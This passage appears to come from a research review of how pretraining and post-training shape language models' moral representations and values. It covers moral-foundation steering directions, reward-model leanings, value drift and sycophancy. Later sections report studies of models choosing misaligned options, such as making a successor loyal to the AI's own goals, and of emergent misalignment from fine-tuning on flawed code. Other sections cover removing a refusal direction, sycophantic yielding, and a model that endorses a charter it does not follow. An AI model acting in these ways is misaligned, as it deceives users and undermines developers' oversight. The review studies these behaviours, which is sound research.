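To test whether the directions affect answers, Yu and colleagues added them to the hidden state while the models rated statements from the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5. They limited the added vector to 20% of the hidden state's typical length. Longer vectors began to damage the models' general abilities, but within this limit, scores on a test of general knowledge fell by at most 2.25 percentage points.

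In 68 of the 70 model-foundation combinations, the answers changed in proportion to the push at the selected layer. A push towards care raised the score for care, and the opposite push lowered it. The size of the effect depended on the model family. Based on the reported slopes, the strongest push raised the matching score by about 0.08 points in the Llama-3.1-8B base model and 0.28 points in the tuned version. In Mistral-7B, the effect grew from 0.03 to 0.52 points after tuning. In the Qwen families, the slopes were two to four times as large before tuning as after. This pattern roughly matches the changes on the Reddit comments, which makes it less likely that either result is due to chance.

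Yu and colleagues scored only the foundation matching each direction, so the questionnaire results don't show that a direction affects that foundation alone. Any direction that made a model choose higher numbers would have raised every score. The researchers also selected the layer with the steepest suitable slope and report no comparison with random directions.

A further experiment partly addresses this problem. The researchers steered the models along the direction from authority to care and measured their answers to a different questionnaire, about personal values, after correcting for a general tendency to give high or low ratings. Moral psychology predicts that a push towards care will raise values such as benevolence and lower values such as tradition and conformity. Five of the seven base models moved in the predicted direction on all six measures, Qwen3-30B on one, and Mistral-7B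 on none. The six measures overlap, so they provide less evidence than six independent measures would, but they indicate that most of these base models link care and authority to broader values much as people do.

### Six directions in the OLMo models

Reblitz-Richardson's August 2026 study, which found a component shared among moral concepts, also compares the directions for different foundations. It covers three base models from Ai2 and adds liberty as a sixth foundation. Each direction comes from a linear probe trained on 32 pairs of sentences, each with one morally charged and one neutral sentence. The cosine similarities between the six directions would be close to 1 if a model had only a general detector of moral content, and close to 0 if it treated the foundations as unrelated.

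In OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine similarity between moral foundations was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees, compared with 0.013 for the matched non-moral concepts. The foundations are therefore distinct but related.

Besides lacking a control for emotional charge, the comparison uses non-moral concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) that have little to do with one another. The six foundations all concern how people treat persons, groups or things they value, so we would expect some similarity among them whether or not the model has a moral component. Six related non-moral concepts, such as six kinds of illness or six sports, would make a fairer baseline.

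The value of 0.26 also depends on the method. Subtracting averages, as Yu and colleagues did, gave higher similarities than training probes, with an average of 0.41 at one middle layer of OLMo-2 7B. Reblitz-Richardson then computed a second set of directions from 30 of the psychologists' original vignettes, five per foundation. The similarity between the first and second directions for the same foundation was only 0.07 for authority and 0.14 to 0.21 for the others. Directions for the same foundation from different texts were thus less alike than directions for different foundations from the same text. Five vignettes give a noisy estimate, and the comparisons used different layers, but the result suggests that much of each direction is specific to the sentences used to compute it.

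Better evidence that the directions reflect something about their foundations comes from 300 dilemmas that each set two foundations against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of the 15 pairs of foundations and measured how much of its direction lay in the plane spanned by the two foundations' directions. At the best layers, the average share was 11.8%, compared with 4.4% for planes of unrelated foundations. The difference is reliable, but on average nearly 90% of a dilemma direction remains unexplained, and a Claude model wrote both the dilemmas and the original sentences.

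### Early in training

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the measurement at the same 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B as in the earlier work on moral vocabulary.

| Training step | Average similarity of the six directions | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 0.96–0.98 |

The similarity rises within the first 5,000 steps, about 10 billion tokens, and then slowly falls. The model may first learn what moral sentences have in common and then gradually distinguish the foundations. But part of the early rise could be an artefact. A probe that barely beats guessing finds a mostly random direction, and random directions in a 2,048-dimensional space have almost no similarity. As the probes become more accurate, the measured similarity would rise even if the underlying relation between the foundations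 stayed the same. The decline after step 5,000 is harder to explain this way because accuracy had already levelled off. Measuring the non-moral concepts at the same checkpoints would show whether either change is specific to morality.

### No sign of the individualizing and binding clusters

Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence that care, fairness and liberty form an individualizing cluster and the other three foundations a binding one, but the test could not have given a statistically significant result. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so even if the predicted division had fitted best, the p-value would have been 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-values for OLMo-2 1B ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, and the predicted division never ranked higher than fourth of the ten. These results are mildly discouraging for the theory, but the test could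 easily have missed a small effect.

Yu and colleagues used the Reddit comments to compare the foundations in pairs. Loyalty and authority were close together in all fourteen models, with distances from 0.06 to 0.27. Contrary to the theory, fairness was nearer to authority than to care in twelve models. Sanctity was far from the other foundations in twelve. In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the distance from authority was 0.82 for sanctity and 0.07 for loyalty.

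The two studies agree that loyalty and authority are similar, and these foundations have the most similar directions in the last layer of OLMo-2 1B. The studies may disagree less about sanctity than they seem to. Reblitz-Richardson's clustering often paired sanctity with care, but those two are less similar than the average pair in all three layers for which the paper prints every value. The clustering may have paired them because both lie far from the other foundations, which is roughly what Yu and colleagues found.

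### Several moral dimensions or one dimension of harm

Yu and colleagues present their results as support for theories with several moral dimensions over the view that morality reduces to perceived harm. In their appendix, they warn against treating the geometry as a direct test of whether Moral Foundations Theory describes human minds. That caution is justified, because neither their study nor Reblitz-Richardson's measured perceived harm or ruled out topic as an explanation.

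The directions could plausibly track topics rather than moral foundations. The balance between care and authority varies so much between subreddits that a direction separating only family quarrels from elections would also separate these two foundations. Yu and colleagues also broke their directions down into sparse autoencoder features, many of which look like topics. In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, features close to the authority direction responded to company hierarchies and to job titles such as "assistant professor". In the base version, two rare features for sanctity responded to Christian education for children.

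A fairer test would compare acts in the same setting, such as a nurse slapping a patient, taking a bribe to move one up the waiting list, or ignoring a doctor's order. If directions from other settings still separated these acts, topic would be a poor explanation. Researchers could then ask people how much harm they perceive in each act and check whether the directions still separate acts with equal ratings. Only separation among equally rated acts would count against the harm-based account.

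A model could also recognise several kinds of moral concern and still judge them all by the same process. Liga and colleagues found the same attention heads behind moral and non-moral verdicts, which is some evidence for this. The harm-based account is a theory of how people reach judgments, so it doesn't require cruelty and treason to look alike in every respect. On present evidence, base models distinguish at least care, sanctity and a cluster around authority as subject matter, but we don't yet know whether perceived harm drives their verdicts.

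### Whether post-training rewires the directions

The claim that post-training doesn't create moral structure has good support. All seven base models showed some separation. OLMo-2 1B provides stronger evidence because its six probes were about 97% accurate after less than 4% of training, well before any instruction data in a late training stage could have affected them. The claim is weakest for the Llama models, where directions that worked in nearly every layer appeared only after tuning.

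"Rewired" is a stronger claim, because it implies that the tuned model still uses the base model's directions in a modified form. Yu and colleagues computed new directions for every model and compared how well each set separated the comments. Two models could separate them equally well along entirely different directions, so this comparison can't show whether tuning modified the representation or replaced it.

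In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether directions taken from base models still work in the tuned versions, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For truthfulness, the base and tuned directions were very similar. In Llama, a probe trained on the base model classified true and false statements in the tuned model with accuracy within 4 percentage points of the tuned model's own probe on all six datasets. Steering the tuned model with the base direction also worked about as well as steering it with its own.

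Refusal in the fully tuned Llama model, by contrast, evidently depended on a direction that the base model's own examples did not reveal. The tuned model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left it at 95%. Adding its own direction made it refuse 100% of harmless requests, while adding the base direction made it refuse only 8%. The base and tuned models were still somewhat connected, since adding the base direction to a version with only supervised fine-tuning produced refusals 85% of the time.

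Moral foundations seem more likely to behave like truthfulness than like refusal, because moral foundations and truthfulness are both properties of the text a model reads, while refusal is something an assistant does. Qian and colleagues' finding that a truthfulness direction from halfway through pretraining could steer a chat model fits this expectation, but nobody appears to have run a similar test for moral foundations. Yu and colleagues could do so with their existing vignettes and comments, by projecting each tuned model's hidden states onto the directions from its base version. If the separation stayed about the same, "rewired" would be a fair description. Even then, the tuned model could express quite different values, because the test would measure only what it represents.

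## What fine-tuning and preference training do to inherited values

Yu and colleagues argue that a model can keep its internal distinctions between kinds of moral concern after post-training. Its answers to moral questions can still change. Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether the values a model expresses also survive post-training. One finds that supervised fine-tuning sets most of a model's final stances. The other finds that reward models, which score answers during preference training, keep leanings from the base models they were built on.

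### Stances after supervised fine-tuning

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models through post-training: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They measured values as stances on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, with 50 questions per topic. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. The model's stance on a topic is the average of these probabilities over all its answers. If support for immigration averages 0.30 before post-training and 0.45 afterwards, it has drifted by 0.15. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

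They fine-tuned the models on one of two public datasets, neither of which was meant to teach values. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca of synthetic instructions with answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The datasets differ in the same way, as 72.3% of WildChat's examples related to the 11 topics were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The base model was the same, so the difference must come from the fine-tuning data.

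Bhatia and colleagues then applied three preference training methods: PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF), DPO, and SimPO (a simplified relative of DPO). They concluded that common preference datasets cause "minimal to no value drift". The table shows the changes for three topics after training on one such dataset, UltraFeedback.

| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
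| Abortion | Support | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Abortion | Neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Immigration | Neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | Support | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Climate change | Neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

"Minimal" fairly describes some of these changes, but not all of them. The 0.27 shift from SimPO on climate change is larger than the 0.15 that Alpaca added on immigration.

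The researchers attribute the smaller effect to the datasets, in which preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in style, such as length and tone, and rarely in stance. To test this, they created 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposing answer. When they labelled the supportive answers as better, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15. PPO left it unchanged, probably because it penalises departures from the fine-tuned model. Preference training can therefore change a model's stances, but few answer pairs in common datasets differ in stance.

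Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining out of their study, so their results don't show how much of a base model's outlook remains after later training. A drift towards neutrality is weak evidence that a value has disappeared. WildChat's answers come from GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides, and a model trained on them may learn to sound balanced about immigration whatever else it has learned about the subject. Having the fine-tuned model continue a newspaper column, outside the chat format, would help show whether it still has the base model's leaning.

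In 2026 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, applied only supervised fine-tuning, and compared them with the versions that Google released. The two versions of each model behaved much alike on harmful requests, alignment dilemmas and programming tasks that offered a chance to cheat. The team attributes this behavior to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, since the experiment cannot separate their effects, and warns against extending the result to other model families.

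### Love and freedom in reward models

Developers build a reward model from a language model by changing its output to a single score, r. In training, the usual formula turns the difference between two answers' scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A scores 2 points more than answer B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time.

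In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built from Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 versions of a question, half asking for the best thing (such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?") and half for the worst. They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency, the pursuit of individual goals (such as "success" and "freedom"), and with communion, the forming and keeping of relationships (such as "love" and "family"). Agency and communion are broad values rather than moral norms, because preferring freedom to love doesn't forbid anything.

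The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The effect was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). On average, the ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama models. So even the Llama models put more communion words than agency words at the top, and they favored agency only relative to the Gemma models.

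The reversal is an important check because a model could rank a word highly just because it is a common answer. Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis with a moral foundations dictionary. When the question was about the greatest thing, the Gemma reward models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher than the Llama ones did, and words for authority and fairness lower. When it was about the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The Gemma reward models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher for both questions, which is hard to interpret as valuing either. The evidence for inherited leanings is therefore good for agency, communion and care, but weak for the other foundations.

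### Tracing the leaning back to pretraining

The same developer trained two of the reward models on the same preference data, yet the one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest and the one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. To find the source of this difference, Christian and colleagues ranked 82 nouns by the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave them as answers. The same contrast appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions, so it must have existed before Google and Meta began post-training.

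They also searched the whole vocabulary for the words on which two models differ most. For a word with probability *p* in Gemma and *q* in Llama, the score is

score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

The second factor, the log difference, measures how much more likely the word is in Llama than in the other model. On its own, it would favour words that both models almost never produce. In an invented example, a junk word has a probability of 0.000000001 in the other model and 0.000001 in Llama, which gives a log difference of 6.9. The word "love" has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20, which give a log difference of −1.1. After weighting by the average probability, the junk word scores almost zero and "love" scores −0.44.

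For the greatest-thing question, "Freedom" had the highest real score of any token (0.50) and "Love" had the second-lowest (−0.39), above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. This is strong evidence of a real difference between the families, at least for one-word answers, because no one had chosen these two words for the search.

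To see whether preference training removes the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early, then levelled off about a third of the way through training. With subsets of another dataset, more data left a smaller gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to overcome the difference.

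That is a fairly modest amount of data, so "resistant" may be too strong for the contrast between Llama and Gemma. But reward models built from Qwen, which leaned even more towards communion than Gemma's did, still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models also still differed widely after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which could preserve its leanings too.

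The researchers infer from the highest-scoring words that these leanings would affect an assistant. A direct test would be to train two copies of one assistant, one with each kind of reward model. The effect might be small, because PPO changed stances only a little in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Bhatia and colleagues compare the effects of different fine-tuning data on the same base model, while Christian and colleagues compare the effects of the same preference data on different base models. The invented figures below give the probability that a model supports some policy after fine-tuning, and show how both studies could find a clear effect.

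| | Dataset X | Dataset Y |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Base model B | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Switching the fine-tuning dataset changes support by 0.40, while switching the base model changes it by 0.10. Fine-tuning therefore sets most of the final stance, but pretraining still has a lasting effect. Researchers could correctly reach either conclusion, depending on whether they compare datasets or base models.

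The two studies support each other on preference training. If preferred and rejected answers rarely differ in values, the data will do little to change an assistant's stances or remove a reward model's leaning. Training reward models on Bhatia and colleagues' synthetic pairs would be a good test of this explanation.

The measures also differ. Bhatia and colleagues classify whole answers about politically contested topics, which fine-tuning data often cover. Those data probably contain much less about whether love is greater than freedom, so a model could keep its inherited leaning on that question because nothing in post-training addresses it.

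The studies are harder to reconcile on supervised fine-tuning, since the contrast between Gemma and Llama survived Google's and Meta's own fine-tuning. The best way to compare the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning is to fine-tune several base models on each of several datasets. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) did this for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in reasoning, and found that models with the same pretraining resembled each other much more than models with the same instruction data did. This is evidence that pretraining can dominate, but instruction data may have less effect on reasoning errors than on political stances.

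Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how easily each method replaces a leaning that a model already has. They used 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. The agreement score is

agreement = answers matching Democrats / (answers matching Democrats + answers matching Republicans)

Copies of the Llama-3.1-8B base model fine-tuned on different mixtures of the two parties' answers scored from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought every copy to about 0.5. DPO on a balanced mixture left the copies close to their starting scores, and moving an extreme copy to 0.5 took a clear majority of answers from the other party.

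This fits Bhatia and colleagues' view that supervised fine-tuning is the stage that resets stances. But the leanings in this experiment came from an earlier round of fine-tuning on the same questions. Leanings that a model picked up from trillions of tokens of ordinary text might be harder to remove.

Post-training can shift different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. Instruction tuning made Llama more likely to allow the personal preference, but made Mistral and DeepSeek more likely to follow the norm.

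### Moral verdicts under pressure

A model's stance is of limited use if the model abandons it as soon as a user disagrees, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) measured sycophancy at 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, across 30 open models. Their main test used 240 short moral accounts from the ETHICS dataset. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts.

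The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in one run and "acceptable" in another, so that every checkpoint started from the same position. A user then stated the opposite opinion, challenged the verdict or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. The amount of yielding is

yielding = P(verdict changes after the opposing opinion) − P(verdict changes after the neutral remark)

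Subtracting the second term matters because models often drop the first verdict without any pressure. OLMo-3 7B did so 46% of the time at the end of its first pretraining stage.

Most of the models already yielded before post-training. In OLMo-3 7B, yielding rose from 0.24 to 0.59 in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction data entered the mix. In Apertus, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. From base to final model, yielding typically changed by 0.11, rising in some models and falling in others. These results undermine the common view that preference training creates sycophancy, although the rise in OLMo-3 7B probably comes from the instruction data rather than ordinary web text.

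Huang and Cai then asked whether a base model yields on the same moral questions as the final model. Some questions are unstable even without pressure, so they first predicted the final model's yielding from the earlier checkpoint's unpressured answers. They then measured how much the checkpoint's answers under pressure improved the prediction:

I = 1 − (error with both kinds of answer / error with unpressured answers only)

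I is 0.03 if the error falls from 100 to 97, and 0.90 if it falls to 10. Across 29 models, the median I for the base was 0.03 and the highest was 0.31. In a closer comparison of six final models, I was 0.85 to 0.98 for the checkpoint after DPO and at most 0.44 for a sibling, a model with the same base but different post-training.

On the peanut account, two models fine-tuned from the same Llama-3.1 8B base responded very differently to the opposing opinion. It raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own instruction-tuned model.

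The base model predicted the behaviour of later models much better when they had skipped supervised fine-tuning. For five versions of OLMo-3 7B trained from the base by reinforcement learning alone, the value of *I* was 0.94 after training on mathematics, 0.91 on code, 0.81 on general tasks, 0.58 on a mixture and 0.33 on following instructions. This again suggests that supervised fine-tuning is the stage that replaces inherited behaviour, although training on mathematics may also simply change a model less overall.

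The calculation sets aside whatever the unpressured answers already predict, so these figures don't show that moral verdicts themselves fail to survive. A base model could predict very well which acts the final model condemns but poorly when the final model will change its verdict under pressure. The researchers could use the same data to test whether the verdicts survive by comparing each base model's unpressured verdicts with those of its final version.

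More seems to persist inside the models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the attention heads that carry a user's stated opinion already do so in the base model. The ten strongest early heads had more than twice the effect in the instruction-tuned version (0.116) as in the base model (0.051). So post-training can strengthen an inherited mechanism and still change the questions on which a model defers to the user.

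### Changing the pretraining text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the pretraining text and tested the effect after post-training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the content about AI systems. For two of the models, roughly 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well or badly in high-stakes situations.

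The researchers tested the models on 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the new system loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned option. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in the first column of results but not scenarios like those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Covered scenarios | Other scenarios |
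|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then had the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations for supervised fine-tuning and 270,000 preference pairs for DPO. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model whose training text included documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned option in 9% of the covered scenarios, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training worked almost as well, with a difference of 2 percentage points after post-training.

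This is the most direct evidence that something from pretraining text can survive a realistic amount of post-training. But the documents covered the test closely, averaging about 2,800 per scenario, so the low rates on the other scenarios are more impressive. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests rather than deception or power-seeking, so they did little to counteract what the model had learned earlier. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition.

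After post-training, the model that had read about misaligned AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text, which is not what we would expect if models simply inherited values from their training text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. The experiment concerned beliefs about how AI systems behave, which could work differently from norms about theft or betrayal.

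In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI systems with compassion for animals. This model scored 77% on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. The document-trained model had seen about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so its original lead may have come more from the amount of data than from its format. The amount of data could also explain why Tice and colleagues' effect lasted longer, since they used about 5.5 billion synthetic tokens and Brazilek and Tidmarsh used 5 million.

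A small number of contrary fine-tuning examples may undo values that a model learned from a large amount of text. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained the base model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%.

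In conversation, both versions still described the charter and endorsed it about equally often, so a questionnaire would not have detected the change. This is a clear case of a model stating a norm that it doesn't act on.

Everyday morality may be more durable than these results suggest, because millions of independent stories, arguments and apologies support a real norm, and an invented charter lacks that support. Researchers could check this by removing most discussion of one ordinary norm, such as the privacy of letters, from a pretraining corpus and testing the model before and after standard post-training.

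### Elasticity and emergent misalignment

An earlier theory predicted that pretraining would usually have more influence than alignment. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared a model to springs in series, in which the stiffest spring stretches least. They argued that further training disturbs what a model learned from a large dataset less than what it learned from a small one. Pretraining uses far more text than alignment, so a little extra fine-tuning should push the model back towards its pretrained behaviour, a tendency they called elasticity.

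In one study's main test, researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had received more safe examples lost their safety faster at first, then more slowly. The same happened when models were trained on positive film reviews and then on negative ones. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

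These experiments show that fine-tuning is easy to undo, but not that models return to the values of their pretraining text. The second round trained the models on unsafe answers, so they could have been learning from those answers rather than returning to earlier values. Later results also fit poorly with the idea that models generally return to their pretraining values. Liu and colleagues reset political leanings with one more round of supervised fine-tuning, and in Baines and colleagues' experiment a few examples overrode a much larger body of earlier text.

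Narrow fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior far outside the subject of the training. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on code with security flaws and found that it began to give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, a result they called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), misaligned answers made up 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the same code appeared as material for a security course.

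One explanation is that the model treats the flawed code as evidence about its author and starts to write like a malicious person in general. The ability to imitate bad characters may therefore survive from pretraining. The 2026 study found a small set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that seems to provide this ability. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But that model had already gone through instruction tuning, so the directions may not have come from pretraining.

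Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, provide some evidence that emergent misalignment originates before fine-tuning. They used a pretrained model's internal response to particular questions to partly predict how misaligned its answers would be after narrow fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause as contested. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on stories of well-behaved AI did not protect their models against emergent misalignment.
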